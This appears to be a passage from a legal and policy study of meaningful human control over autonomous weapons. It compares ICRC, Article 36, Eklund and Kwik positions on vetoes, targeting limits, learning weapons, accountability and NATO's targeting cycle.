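Compliance also depends on what "taking part" means. If a person must approve every strike, no autonomous weapon can comply, because it would no longer select and engage targets without human intervention. The Modern War Institute accepts that such approval would count as meaningful control but objects that it cancels the advantage of autonomy. Requiring only a power of veto is less restrictive, because the weapon proceeds unless somebody stops it.

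### What a human veto is worth

Jamming is the most obvious obstacle to a veto, and some states want autonomy precisely so that an attack can continue without communications. iPRAW wants weapons to stop using force immediately when they fail. If losing the link counts as a failure, an enemy can stop a compliant weapon by jamming it. Otherwise, the weapon keeps attacking when its operator can no longer see what it is doing.

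Even with a perfect communications link, a veto is useless if the operator has too little time to use it. Human Rights Watch (2025), which campaigns for a treaty, agrees that control need not be absolute and says that the value of a "kill switch" depends on the time available. This point applies most strongly to air defence, where an incoming missile may leave an operator only seconds. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems with automated and autonomous features, concludes that human control over them has become effectively meaningless in some situations.

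People are also poor at watching machines that usually work. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) considers it unreasonable to expect a supervisor to stay vigilant the whole time. An operator in a command centre may see nothing happen for a long time, then suddenly have to make sense of an emergency. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes the problem worse.

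Puscas gives an example in which human involvement did not prevent a mistake. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. A badly designed display made the crew think the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was moving away. The crew also trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much and failed to challenge the identification of the airliner as a fighter.

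Researchers call a related problem the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. Article 36 and the ICRC both ask for a reliable weapon and for a person who can intervene. One weapon can have both, but each gain in reliability makes the operator less likely to be ready when the weapon fails. To keep operators alert, designers can send them prompts or have them search the display for particular objects. An expert whom Puscas interviewed thought the real solution was to give operators meaningful tasks.

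These findings weaken the claim that a link guarantees control, but they don't show that a weapon without a link is safer. As Kwik points out, the person who decides to launch can make the same mistakes through ignorance or over-trust. Without a link, nobody can correct those mistakes after launch.

A conditional rule fits this evidence better than either a universal requirement or none. Estonia (2019) told the GGE that the need for human control does not come from any discrete rule of international law and that control is a practical means of compliance. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, finds that IHL sets no specific degree of intervention, but argues that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their legal obligations in the operation. By that standard, a munition that circles for hours above a road used by refugees needs a communications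 link, while one that crosses an empty stretch of sea in two minutes may not. Chengeta's rule would be stricter. A state worried about jamming would also want to know who decides whether an area is empty enough to operate without a link.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, even where no civilians are present. It argues that a person's legal protection can depend on facts no sensor measures. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as they are taking part in the hostilities. Surrender is also hard to recognise. The ICRC says states disagree on whether a white flag signals surrender or only a wish to talk. A swarm that kept striking wounded or surrendering soldiers could leave no survivors, and the law forbids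 fighting on that basis.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns of dangers outside war. Armed groups or criminals might acquire the weapons, and police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

Opponents of a ban can reply that combatants are lawful targets and that a commander can choose a place where nobody else is present. Even Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), which supports a ban, concedes that existing law might permit such weapons if the user effectively excludes civilians for as long as the weapon operates. Delegates have also heard the argument that more human control could sometimes make targeting less precise. iPRAW asked states for examples in which autonomy had improved the choice of target, not just how accurately the weapon hit it.

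Some supporters of the technology go further and suggest weapons that hold their fire when they detect a civilian or an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this reverses a legal presumption. Attackers must treat people as civilians unless there is evidence to the contrary, but such a weapon would spare only those its sensors recognised as protected, which would put the burden on civilians to look like civilians.

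Restricting an autonomous weapon to areas empty of civilians addresses only some of the reasons for banning it. The restriction removes most of the risk to civilians but does not protect a wounded soldier. It also does not address Article 36's moral objection, which is that the weapon reduces a person, whether soldier or civilian, to a few data points and kills on that basis.

The ban would not cover every weapon that kills people. Article 36 distinguishes between using a target profile for people and harming people as an outcome, and the wording that the ICRC proposed in 2026 covers weapons that people trigger or whose profile represents people. Neither would ban a weapon that recognises tanks, although it would kill their crews.

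### Targets that are military by nature

An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use, if attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship is military by nature. A hotel becomes a target by use when troops stay there, and a bridge can become one by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it.

The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. Such objects change status less often and are usually easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A target profile can describe a bus but not what it is being used for, and a bus that carried soldiers when the weapon took off may be carrying civilians an hour later. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text included this limit, and the ICRC asked governments in August 2026 to restore it.

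However, the limit would rule out some attacks that existing law allows. Suppose an armed group fights from ordinary pickup trucks in a desert, and surveillance shows no other vehicle within an hour's drive. A munition with ten minutes of fuel would run little risk of hitting a civilian truck, but the ICRC's rule would forbid the attack because the trucks are military only by use. An army whose enemy has few tanks would lose much of the weapon's value. The ICRC bases its case partly on the lower risk presented by objects that are military by nature, which supports strict limits on other targets more clearly than it supports excluding them entirely.

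One argument for the exclusion is that a fixed category is easier to apply than a case-by-case estimate of risk. But a weapon's target profile can still match things other than the intended target. Article 36 describes a weapon that recognises the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander could intend it only for armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, but it would still strike civilian cars. The exclusion works only if the user also knows everything that fits the profile.

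### Weapons that go on learning in the field

In 2019 the ICRC argued that a weapon whose critical functions can learn, change or adapt after deployment is inherently unpredictable, beyond human control and unlawful. The user assesses the weapon when activating it, and that assessment no longer applies once the weapon's behaviour changes. By December 2025 the ICRC had stated the legal conclusion more cautiously, saying such weapons would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature.

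Article 36 focuses on changes to the target profile. If a weapon revised its profile during an attack, the commander would have judged the legality of attacking a target description that the weapon no longer used. A manufacturer might argue that no change needed a new review because reviewers had already approved the weapon's capacity to change. Article 36 believes this argument would defeat the purpose of reviews, because what counts as a target is central to any legal assessment of the weapon.

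The case for permitting learning in the field is that conditions change during a mission too. Kwik notes that such learning can improve a weapon's performance and adaptability while making it less predictable. He treats it as a setting that the commander can switch on or off, and expects that commanders may find it unsuitable for some missions. For example, a munition that learned to recognize a new decoy might hit fewer wrong targets than one with a fixed profile, but the commander could not know in advance whether it had learned that or something else.

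Much of the benefit of learning is available without the risk of letting a munition change its profile in flight. Article 36 accepts changes to a profile between uses, as long as somebody has approved the new profile for that weapon and the commander understands it. A munition could therefore record what it encounters, and engineers could test an update before the next launch. Only the munition already in the air would not get the update. The dispute also narrows if the ban covers target selection but not functions such as navigation, where adjusting for wind does not change what the weapon will attack.

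### Three weapons put to the test

A ship's close-in gun tracks incoming missiles and fires at them within seconds, but a sailor can switch it off. The radar-hunting munition considered here has no link after launch. An operator steers an attack drone by video until jamming cuts the connection, and the drone then finishes the attack alone, either by following the vehicle the operator had already picked or by looking for another that fits a profile.

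| Demand | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Drone following a chosen vehicle | Drone seeking a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person can stop the strike | Yes, if there is time | No | Not after the link fails | Not after the link fails |
| No human targets | Met | Met | Met | Depends on its profile |
| Only targets military by nature | Met | Met, if only military radars fit the profile | Depends on the operator's choice | Depends on its profile |
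| No learning after launch | Met, if its software is fixed | Met, if its profile is fixed | Unclear if it updates its image of the vehicle | Met, if its profile is fixed |

The gun passes all four tests on paper, even though its operator has the least time. Its real safeguards are the narrow task and the crew's decision about when to switch it on. The control needed depends on the task. According to iPRAW, design and continued supervision could provide meaningful control against incoming munitions, but if the same system also fired back at the source, somebody would first have to understand the situation there and make a legal judgement. The source might be a mortar crew in a residential street, which would also raise the questions of targeting people and of limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

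For the munition, only the link is in dispute. Chengeta's rule would exclude the munition. Its legality under the ICRC's 2019 reasoning would depend on how likely the situation around the radars was to change during the flight. The ICRC's current proposal could still allow it if it had a self-destruction mechanism. Adding a link would satisfy everyone where there is no jamming, but jamming is likely near air defences, so the requirements would still conflict on some of the missions for which an army would buy the weapon.

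The drone is the hardest case, partly because it may not count as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has picked, so a drone that follows the chosen vehicle would not be subject to the ICRC's proposed limits, including the one restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. An operator could therefore pick a bus after judging that it was full of soldiers at that moment. If the operator locked the drone on to a soldier instead, the proposed ban on human targets would not apply either, even though the soldier might surrender after the link failed and the drone would not detect it.

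Once the drone searches for a new target, it is selecting targets as well as engaging them, and all the ICRC's limits apply. The characterization that governments agreed on in September 2026 depends on what a system can do, so a drone with a search function might count as autonomous even on a mission where the operator had disabled that function.

The drone also shows a weakness in the distinction between direct and indirect control. When the GGE chair asked in 2025 whether indirect control could sometimes be enough, Human Rights Watch replied that this was hard to answer without clearer definitions, because the background paper only implied that kill switches were direct control and pre-set parameters indirect. The drone's operator has both a kill switch and pre-set parameters until the jamming starts, and only the parameters afterwards. A rule that requires direct control at launch would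 permit the drone, but one that requires it until impact would forbid using it on the missions its autonomy was designed for.

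## Merging the lists by common elements and causal links

Two legal researchers sorted the items by subject and treated each group as a single requirement. This avoids keeping every item from every list, which would produce a text few governments would accept, or keeping only the shared items, which would leave almost nothing. Amanda Musco Eklund did this in 2020 for nine positions in the debate. In 2022, Jonathan Kwik applied the idea to a much larger body of writing and also worked out how meeting one requirement makes it possible to meet another.

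### Eklund's key elements

In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), a master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Eklund compared the positions of the ICRC, iPRAW, Article 36, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the United States, Russia, Sweden, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents much of the developing world. She chose them to cover governments and groups that consider existing law sufficient, those that want some regulation but not necessarily a treaty, and those that want a ban. Her material, mostly from the GGE, runs to November 2019.

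She read each document for anything about how people should control autonomy in weapons, then looked for themes that recurred. She found seven:

- context-control, meaning limits on the weapon's task, targets, area and time, or on the surroundings themselves
- an understanding of the weapon
- an understanding of the place where it will operate
- predictable and reliable behaviour
- supervision by a person who can intervene
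- accountability
- ethics and human dignity

Kwik counts only the first six as elements of control. He regards ethics as a reason for wanting control, not a part of it.

Eklund also compared four of the more detailed positions, those of the ICRC, iPRAW, Article 36 and the United States. All four have an entry under both kinds of understanding, under predictability and reliability, and under supervision and intervention. This is far more agreement than an item-by-item comparison shows, but some of it comes from the breadth of the headings. Under supervision and intervention, the ICRC wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it, while the United States asks for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions. A munition with a well-marked switch on its launcher and no radio might satisfy the American wording but would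 not satisfy the ICRC's.

Eklund explains context-control with the example of a weapon already in service. A projectile releases two submunitions over an area the crew has chosen. Each submunition detonates if its sensors find an object matching its target profile, and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can control the submunitions after launch, so people exercise control beforehand, when they program the profile, check the weather, calculate the trajectory and choose the area.

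Eklund's remark about predictability mattered most for later work. She suggested, without developing the idea, that predictability might be a "goal-element" that the other elements serve. Limits on the context make the outcome more predictable, and so does understanding the weapon or its surroundings. If she is right, a list that puts predictability next to understanding mixes an end with a means to it, and the two should not be compared as alternatives.

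She did not think she had produced the basis for a treaty either. She concluded that governments had still not defined meaningful human control well enough to regulate with it, because words like "understanding" have no fixed meaning and someone has to interpret them in each case. She also warned that the debate relied heavily on the law of war. The right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights would add requirements such as national regulations, a test of absolute necessity, and an ability to tell which body of law governs a given use of force. Kwik's framework, built for military targeting, does not accommodate these additions.

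### How Kwik collected and sorted the statements

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik began with two hypotheses. The first was that seemingly contradictory positions share a coherent core when stated abstractly enough. The second was that the parts of this core depend on each other in a fixed order, so that a commander can satisfy a later part only after satisfying the earlier ones.

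His sources were statements, reports and academic writing published between 2013 and 2021 by governments, campaign groups, international organisations and individual authors. He included any condition that an author stated or implied was necessary for control or contributed to it. He also included sources that gave only a partial list, such as those that argued only for better training. Authors did not have to use the word "meaningful" if they were writing about the same debate.

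Kwik gave every statement equal weight. Eklund had valued governments' positions more highly because governments make international law, although she found the campaigners and researchers more thorough. Equal weight makes sense in a search for good criteria, since a criterion can be sound whoever proposes it. But it makes the result a poor forecast of what governments would sign, because one law review article counts as much as the position of the United States, which can block a text in Geneva.

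Kwik then coded the statements, assigning each to a category. He started with Eklund's six elements as provisional categories and merged or divided them as the statements accumulated. He calls the resulting categories *facets*. He then searched the same material for causal claims by looking for phrases such as "is a function of", "would require" and "can be achieved by". He calls these causal links *processes*. One example is Eklund's observation that context-control increases predictability.

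Kwik made Eklund's two kinds of understanding parts of one facet and moved supervision and intervention under context control. He kept predictability and accountability as facets and added the choice of weapon as a new one. Because he started from Eklund's categories, the similarity between their results is not independent evidence for either. He cites his sources under each facet but does not count them, so it is hard to tell which facets have broad support and which are supported by only a few authors.

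### The five facets

The framework centers on the deployer, the person who decides to use the weapon in a given operation. The operator, who may supervise the weapon after launch, has a role only when there is a live link to it.

| Facet | Part | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Technical | Understanding the weapon's sensors, munitions, software, accuracy and limits |
| | Contextual | Understanding the place of use, from up-to-date intelligence |
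| | Interaction | Understanding how the weapon will react to that place and to enemy countermeasures |
| | Assessment | Finding out after the attack what happened and why |
| Weaponeering | – | Deciding whether to use this weapon at all |
| Context control | System control | Setting the weapon's tasks, permitted targets and other parameters |
| | Operational control | Limiting area and time, or changing the surroundings |
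| | Linked control | Supervising and intervening through a live connection |
| Predictability | – | Being able to foresee the effects of the attack |
| Accountability | – | Being able to hold a person responsible, fairly, for a violation |

Technical awareness requires more than knowing a system's accuracy. Kwik retells a well-known story about a neural network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. It apparently scored well, but an inspection found that its classifications depended on whether the sky was overcast or sunny. A commander who had seen only the score would have trusted the network in any weather. The deployer cannot solve this problem alone, because engineers have to make the software intelligible and the armed forces have to provide training. Kwik treats both as preparation because his framework covers only the operation itself.

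Interaction awareness applies to ordinary weapons too. An artillery officer has to know how the wind will affect a shell. The crew of the radar-hunting munition would have to know, among other things, whether a cheap transmitter imitating a radar could lure the munition away.

"Weaponeering" is a military term for working out what means will have a desired effect on a target. Kwik uses it chiefly for the deployer's power to reject the autonomous weapon and attack in some other way, or not at all. He considers this the ultimate form of human control.

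If the deployer chooses the weapon, system control can include an order to hold fire until someone fires on it, or an absolute ban on a particular action. Under operational control, the deployer might limit its use to a few hours when an area is free of civilians, or have troops close a road to keep civilians out.

Assessment awareness hardly appears in the literature. Kwik inferred it from the fact that armed forces routinely check the results of an attack and use them to plan the next one. The addition is sensible, but it makes the framework partly his own proposal about control rather than purely a merger of other people's.

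### Three lists taken through the method

Kwik demonstrates the first stage with the 2016 lists from Article 36 and the ICRC, together with Thilo Marauhn's two-part test of cognition and volition. Both organisations ask for knowledge of the weapon and its context, so awareness is a common element. Cognition, the decision-maker's knowledge of consequences, builds on that awareness. It also implies prediction, so Kwik groups it with the two demands for a predictable weapon. Volition requires human intent through supervision, programming or deployment. Kwik groups it with the demands for human judgement and intervention as involvement in the weapon's life cycle. Accountability is on both organisations' lists but missing from Marauhn's test. Kwik ignores this omission for the moment because the exercise is about common ground.

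The three lists merge into four elements: awareness, involvement, prediction and accountability. The finished framework divides the material differently. Kwik does not say where each item ends up in it, but his definitions of the facets imply the following placements.

| Demand | Proposed by | Place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable weapon | Article 36, ICRC | Predictability |
| Reliable weapon | Article 36, ICRC | Technical awareness, as knowledge of how reliable the weapon is |
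| Transparent technology | Article 36 | Preparation for technical awareness |
| Information about the technology | Article 36, ICRC | Technical awareness |
| Information about the context | Article 36, ICRC | Contextual awareness |
| Information about the outcome sought | Article 36 | Assumed in weaponeering |
| Timely human judgement and action | Article 36 | Weaponeering and context control |
| Potential for timely intervention | Article 36 | Linked control |
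| Human intervention in development | ICRC | Outside the framework |
| Human intervention in deployment and use | ICRC | Weaponeering and context control |
| Accountability | Article 36, ICRC | Accountability, mainly of the deployer |
| Cognition | Marauhn | Awareness and predictability |
| Volition | Marauhn | Weaponeering, system control or linked control |

Most items fit easily into the framework, and the result is much shorter than the raw lists. However, merging changes some demands. Article 36 and the ICRC want the weapon to be reliable, whereas technical awareness requires the deployer to know how reliable it is. A munition that fails one time in five could satisfy that facet if the deployer knew the failure rate. The original demand would have applied to the manufacturer, but the framework relies on the deployer to reject the munition or use it where failures do no harm.

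The element of involvement also becomes narrower, because it originally covered the weapon's whole life, and a framework limited to the operation excludes the engineer whom the ICRC had in mind. Kwik acknowledges that people exercise judgement before an operation, often decisively, and that some authors would count these earlier phases as part of human control.

### How one facet leads to another

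Suppose the crew of the radar-hunting munition gains technical awareness by learning from the munition's technical documents that it recognises a radar by its signal. The crew gains contextual awareness by learning from intelligence reports that an airport 30 kilometres from the air defences has a similar radar. By combining the two, the crew realises that the munition could dive on the airport, and so gains interaction awareness.

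The crew can now make an informed choice of weapon. If it still wants to use the munition, it can set a search area that excludes the airport and a flight time too short for the munition to get there. The crew bases these limits on what it has learned, and the limits and that knowledge together let it predict what the munition will hit. After the strike, the crew checks the result and corrects its understanding of the weapon for the next attack.

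The example follows the main processes in Kwik's framework. Awareness informs weaponeering and context control, and awareness and context control together produce predictability. All four then contribute to accountability. A list of separate criteria would include knowing the weapon, knowing the area and limiting the flight, but it would not show that the crew has to know about the airport before it can choose a sensible limit.

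In practice, the order is less strict than the arrows show. A crew needs some idea of the effects before it chooses a weapon and a better idea after it sets the limits, so it would probably move back and forth between prediction and control. Kwik's account can accommodate this because interaction awareness already includes a rough prediction, but that makes interaction awareness hard to distinguish from predictability.

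Predictability as a goal also needs qualifying, because a highly predictable weapon can still carry out an unlawful attack. If a weapon will hit every vehicle in a street, predictability lets the deployer see that the attack would be unlawful and call it off.

### The accountability gap and Kwik's answer

Critics often argue that autonomous weapons create an *accountability gap*. Holding someone responsible for a harm generally requires a mental element, such as knowledge or intent, and proof that their act caused the harm. The critics argue that nobody involved with an autonomous weapon meets both conditions. The programmer may understand the software but wrote it long before the strike, while the commander launched the weapon but can claim not to have foreseen the malfunction.

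According to Kwik, the earlier facets supply the mental and causal elements needed for accountability. Awareness and predictability provide the mental element, because a deployer who has studied the weapon and the area can no longer plead ignorance. Weaponeering and context control provide the causal element, because the deployer chose this weapon for this place and decided how tightly to limit it. A reckless choice is a wrongful act even if the machine picked the target. Kwik concludes that accountability "follows naturally" once the deployer has properly met all the preceding facets.

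The answer works well against a careless commander. A crew that knew about the airport and launched without limiting the search area has both the knowledge and the causal role. The answer works less well when the crew has done everything properly and the munition still hits a civilian weather radar because of a flaw that no test had revealed. Kwik's two elements are then both absent, because the crew neither knew of the danger nor made a wrongful choice. He could fairly reply that this is an accident, and that not every misdirected shell makes someone legally responsible. That reply explains why nobody is to blame, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint that autonomous weapons will make such cases common. Kwik mentions that a government could impose liability without fault, along with the objection that this would be unfair.

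A commander who never bothered to study the weapon lacks the knowledge that was supposed to make them responsible, so the blame has to rest on a duty to learn about it.

Kwik took up both problems in his later book, *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), where he asks when commanders are criminally liable for harm that such weapons cause. According to a French-language review by Laugrand (2025), Kwik concludes that the criminal act is the human decision to activate the weapon in particular circumstances. He also concludes that proving the mental element is generally no harder than usual if the commander meant to cause the harm, knew that it would happen, or was negligent.

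The problem arises with offences that depend on consciously taking a risk, a mental state between knowledge and negligence. If the software is opaque, the commander may not be able to tell what the risk is or how large it is. Kwik calls such risks "generic" or "unknown". He also describes "manufactured ignorance", in which commanders could learn about the dangers from earlier deployments but deliberately avoid doing so. The book therefore concedes that part of the gap remains, although the 2022 article had presented it as solved.

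### Disagreements that survive inside the facets

Suppose that one government thinks a commander understands a weapon after reading its test results, and another wants the commander to know why its software chooses one vehicle over another. Both agree that the deployer needs technical awareness, but they disagree about how much is enough. Kwik acknowledges that his framework does not answer this, and he leaves for later research how much transparency governments must build into a weapon and how much intelligence a commander must gather. The framework still helps drafters, because delegates can negotiate how much awareness to require under one heading instead of defending rival phrases.

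Abstraction does more harm when it hides a disagreement. The ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly or wholly for reasons of human dignity. Kwik's framework lets a deployer exclude human targets as a form of system control but doesn't require it. His decision to leave ethics out is coherent, since dignity explains why somemight want control rather than what control consists of. But it also means that two governments could adopt all five facets and still completely disagree about whether a machine may target soldiers.

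Linked control was too contentious to be treated the same way, so Kwik kept it only with a caveat. The framework therefore has two versions. The radar-hunting munition has no link, so it can satisfy only the version without linked control.

In his evidence for the dispute over linked control, Kwik cites the same 2017 article by the legal scholar Alan Schuller both among the sources that object to a strict requirement and among those that consider real-time human participation fundamentally necessary. One of the citations may be a mistake. Schuller may also have rejected a general rule while insisting on a link in some circumstances, in which case the article belongs to neither camp. Kwik gives no page numbers or explanation that would settle the matter. Coding single statements risks counting a qualified argument as support for two opposite positions.

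The framework is not quite neutral on the dispute either. Eklund records the Campaign's view that people lack meaningful control if they exercise it only when they first deploy a weapon. The United States holds that a person can make the necessary legal assessments before activation if the system is reliable enough. Kwik comes much closer to the American position by making the choice of weapon the ultimate form of control and the live link optional. He does so mainly because military doctrine and most of the literature make the commander responsible, but a campaigner would not recognise the result as common ground.

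### Whether strict limits can make up for poor understanding

Kwik writes that the deployer has to complete the awareness facet before deciding on the weapon and its limits, but he accepts in the same article that greatly intensified context control can compensate for deficient awareness. If awareness is strictly necessary, no amount of control should make up for its absence.

Kwik supports the idea of compensation with a 2015 passage by Mark Roorda, who expected commanders who do not understand a weapon to be more inclined to restrict its use. Roorda was describing how a cautious commander would behave, not whether the restrictions would be enough. In another passage Kwik quotes, Jeroen van den Boogaard and Roorda go further, saying that a full capacity to decide on a weapon's use may fully compensate for an inability to understand its effects. This is plainly true of a commander who decides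 against using the weapon, but it is much harder to see how the capacity to decide helps one who launches it anyway.

Other researchers also speak of compensation. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, proposes controls, including some on the weapon's parameters and its environment, to "reduce or compensate for" unpredictability. In an example from Kwik's book that Laugrand relates, a weapon cannot tell a tram from a tank, so the commander confines it to an area without trams.

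The limit works here because the commander already knows that the weapon misidentifies trams as tanks, and knows where the trams run. It makes up for a defect in the weapon, while the commander's awareness is intact. To see what happens when that awareness is missing, suppose that the weapon misidentifies a proportion *e* of the trams it meets as tanks, and that it will meet *n* trams. On average it will attack *e* × *n* of them. If *n* is zero, it will attack no trams whatever the value of *e*, so the commander does not need to know the error rate. If *n* is 40 and the commander has no idea of *e*, the expected number of trams attacked could be anything from none to 40.

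A limit can fully replace knowledge of the weapon's error rate only if it excludes everything the weapon might wrongly attack. To be sure of that, the commander must know the area very well and know that the weapon will stay inside it. Contextual awareness and a minimum of technical awareness therefore seem necessary, while tighter limits can substitute for a deeper understanding of the software. Kwik does not make this distinction himself, but he cites his earlier work with Tom van Engers, which found that a serious lack of technical awareness caused by opaque software would by itself rule out lawful use. That finding makes sense as a minimum that must be met whatever other controls are in place. It fits Article 36's view that each element must reach a sufficient level, though neither Kwik nor Article 36 says what that level is.

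If predictability is the goal, one would expect strength in one of the other facets to make up for some weakness in another. Two crews might be equally confident about the outcome of a strike, one because it knows its munition in detail and the other because it confines a poorly understood munition to an empty stretch of sea. A treaty that set a separate minimum for every facet might reject the second crew's attack even though its outcome was no less certain.

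According to Laugrand, Kwik's book now argues that the rule of precautions obliges commanders to use the context controls he identifies. That makes it harder for commanders to use those controls to justify knowing less about the weapon, because they would have to apply them anyway.

### The later book and its reception

Kwik's book keeps the 2022 framework but renames weaponeering "weapon selection" and predictability "prediction". It also redefines an autonomous weapon as a system that relies at least partly on AI models derived from data. Laugrand points out that most authors define these weapons by their autonomy or by the human role. Kwik's definition would exclude landmines and radar-hunting munitions that only compare signals with a stored description. His later conclusions therefore concern a narrower class of weapons, whose behaviour is harder to foresee.

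Technical awareness is a demanding requirement for these weapons. In a Lieber Institute summary of the book *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), Kwik notes that no amount of battlefield experience would help a commander understand why a reflection from a stained-glass window had made a reliable weapon go wrong. Testers cannot try every possible input. He proposes that programmers, reviewers and commanders agree on an "intended operational environment" for each weapon. One example is daytime use against regular forces in thinly to moderately populated towns and suburbs, without extreme weather. Within that environment, the commander can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment.

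A commander who knows which conditions the tests cover needs to know much less about how the software works, and can concentrate on checking whether the battlefield matches those conditions. Conditions can change during an attack, for instance if a weapon approved for daylight is still searching at dusk, so the deployer would also have to limit its flight time.

The proposal also brings back some of the people whom the 2022 framework left out. Kwik separates the commander's duties from those of the state, which has to supply the definition of the environment, the accuracy figures and the training. The commander cannot change a weapon's reliability or intelligibility once it reaches the front, so demands about design, which had seemed out of place in a framework for deployers, can go among the state's duties. The book ends with flowcharts that take a commander through the decisions, with "reject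 use" as one possible result.

Laugrand praises the book's attention to the operational environment, which he thinks legal writers too often neglect. But he finds the book difficult for anyone without a background in both AI and the law of war, and objects that the technical conditions sometimes overshadow the legal analysis. He also reports the conclusion that using such a weapon without a human operator's prior validation of the targets should in itself count as an indiscriminate attack, which would matter a great deal to the dispute over human approval. Laugrand does not say whether "targets" means individual objects or types of target. Few autonomous weapons could comply if a human had to validate each object, but most could if approving a type of target in advance were enough. He treats the control framework as central to the book, but does not examine whether its five facets fairly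 represent the statements that Kwik merged.

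## Where each criterion falls in military planning and attack

Kwik's framework centres on a single deployer, but in a NATO operation it is hard to say who that is. Politicians approve types of target, analysts identify individual targets, planners match weapons to them, a commander approves the list, and a crew launches the weapon. A criterion such as "the commander understands the weapon" has little practical use until we know which of these people has to meet it, and when.

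### The levels of command and the six phases

NATO distinguishes three levels of command. At the strategic level, the North Atlantic Council, made up of representatives of the member states, decides whether to intervene and what the intervention should achieve. At the operational level, a joint force commander runs the campaign. At the tactical level, component commands for air, land, sea and special forces plan and carry out individual attacks.

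A targeting cycle connects the three levels, running repeatedly from setting objectives, through choosing targets and weapons, to attack and assessment. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases.

| Phase | What people decide | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | What the campaign must achieve, and which kinds of target serve that aim | Joint force commander, within the Council's guidance | Targeting annex to the operation plan |
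| 2. Target development | Which individual objects are useful and lawful targets | A validation board under the joint force commander or a delegate, with intelligence and legal advice | Lists of valid, restricted and protected objects |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapon or other means suits each target, and what civilian harm to expect | Planners, who only recommend | Draft list of targets in order of priority |
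| 4. Commander's decision | Which targets to attack, and which component will attack them | Joint force commander | Approved list, which counts as a formal order |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Route, timing, settings and launch | Component commander and crew | Detailed orders, then the attack |
| 6. Assessment | What the attack achieved, what it harmed and whether to repeat it | Intelligence and operations staff, who advise the commander | Recommendations for the next cycle |

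In practice the phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one. Merel Ekelhof based *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) partly on conversations with more than 50 military practitioners. She points out that people start selecting targets before the first phase, because the Council approves broad "target sets" such as air defences in advance. She also cites an estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

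### Control spread over the whole process

Ekelhof argues that people control an attack through this entire process, of which firing is only a small part. Her example, in the 2018 ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons*, is an F-16 on its way to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation on which bombs to use. The pilot flies to within range, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. Satellite signals then guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis.

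If only the pilot counts, this looks much like the case that Article 36 ruled out, in which a person presses a button because a computer prompts it. Ekelhof accepts that this could be argued either way, since the pilot may know what the target is and expect a particular effect. But she thinks people in the debate are wrong to focus on the pilot. Analysts had established what the compound was, lawyers had reviewed it, planners had estimated the harm, and a commander had approved the target. She calls this "distributed control" and asks whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

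Others have reached similar conclusions. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Mark Roorda (2015) found that weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations if states follow steps like NATO's and humans still decide when and how to use the weapons. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law treats human control as all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

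The comparison with an autonomous weapon fails on target identification. The F-16 pilot did not need to identify the compound because somebody else had, whereas nobody has identified the particular target of a radar-hunting munition. Dividing the work among more people does not provide that identification. Distributed control describes well how people set the limits on such a weapon, but it does not show that those limits are enough.

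Dividing the work also leaves gaps in what each group knows. Ekelhof notes that the staff who approve a target in the second phase have not yet considered which weapon to use. They may know of a civilian radar nearby without knowing that a munition could mistake it for a military one. NATO partly guards against this by holding people at every level responsible for obeying the law, so a lower commander cannot rely solely on an approval from above.

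Ekelhof would also extend the debate to software that is not part of any weapon. A program that sorts surveillance footage affects which objects analysts see, and so which ones reach the target list. She thinks such a program could influence an attack as much as automating the launch would, even if a person still approves the list. Criteria that apply only to the weapon would not cover such a program.

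### A radar attack from approval to assessment

The figures in this example are illustrative. An enemy air-defence radar moves around an area of farmland, 15 kilometres long and 8 wide, that contains a village. The radar transmits for only five minutes in every 30 to avoid detection. The attackers have loitering munitions that fly at 180 kilometres an hour, recognise this type of radar by its signal and have no link to the crew after launch. The launch site is 60 kilometres, or 20 minutes' flight, from the near end of the area. A civilian airport with a similar radar lies 30 kilometres beyond the far end, 105 kilometres from the launch site.

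The joint force commander first states the purpose. If the aim is to let aircraft pass safely for one night, the munition may succeed without hitting anything, because a radar crew that fears it may stop transmitting. If the aim is to destroy the radar, the munition may have to search for longer, which adds risk. The outcome sought affects every later setting here, although Article 36's is the only main list that includes it. The commander also records any general limits, such as a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only military radars and never people.

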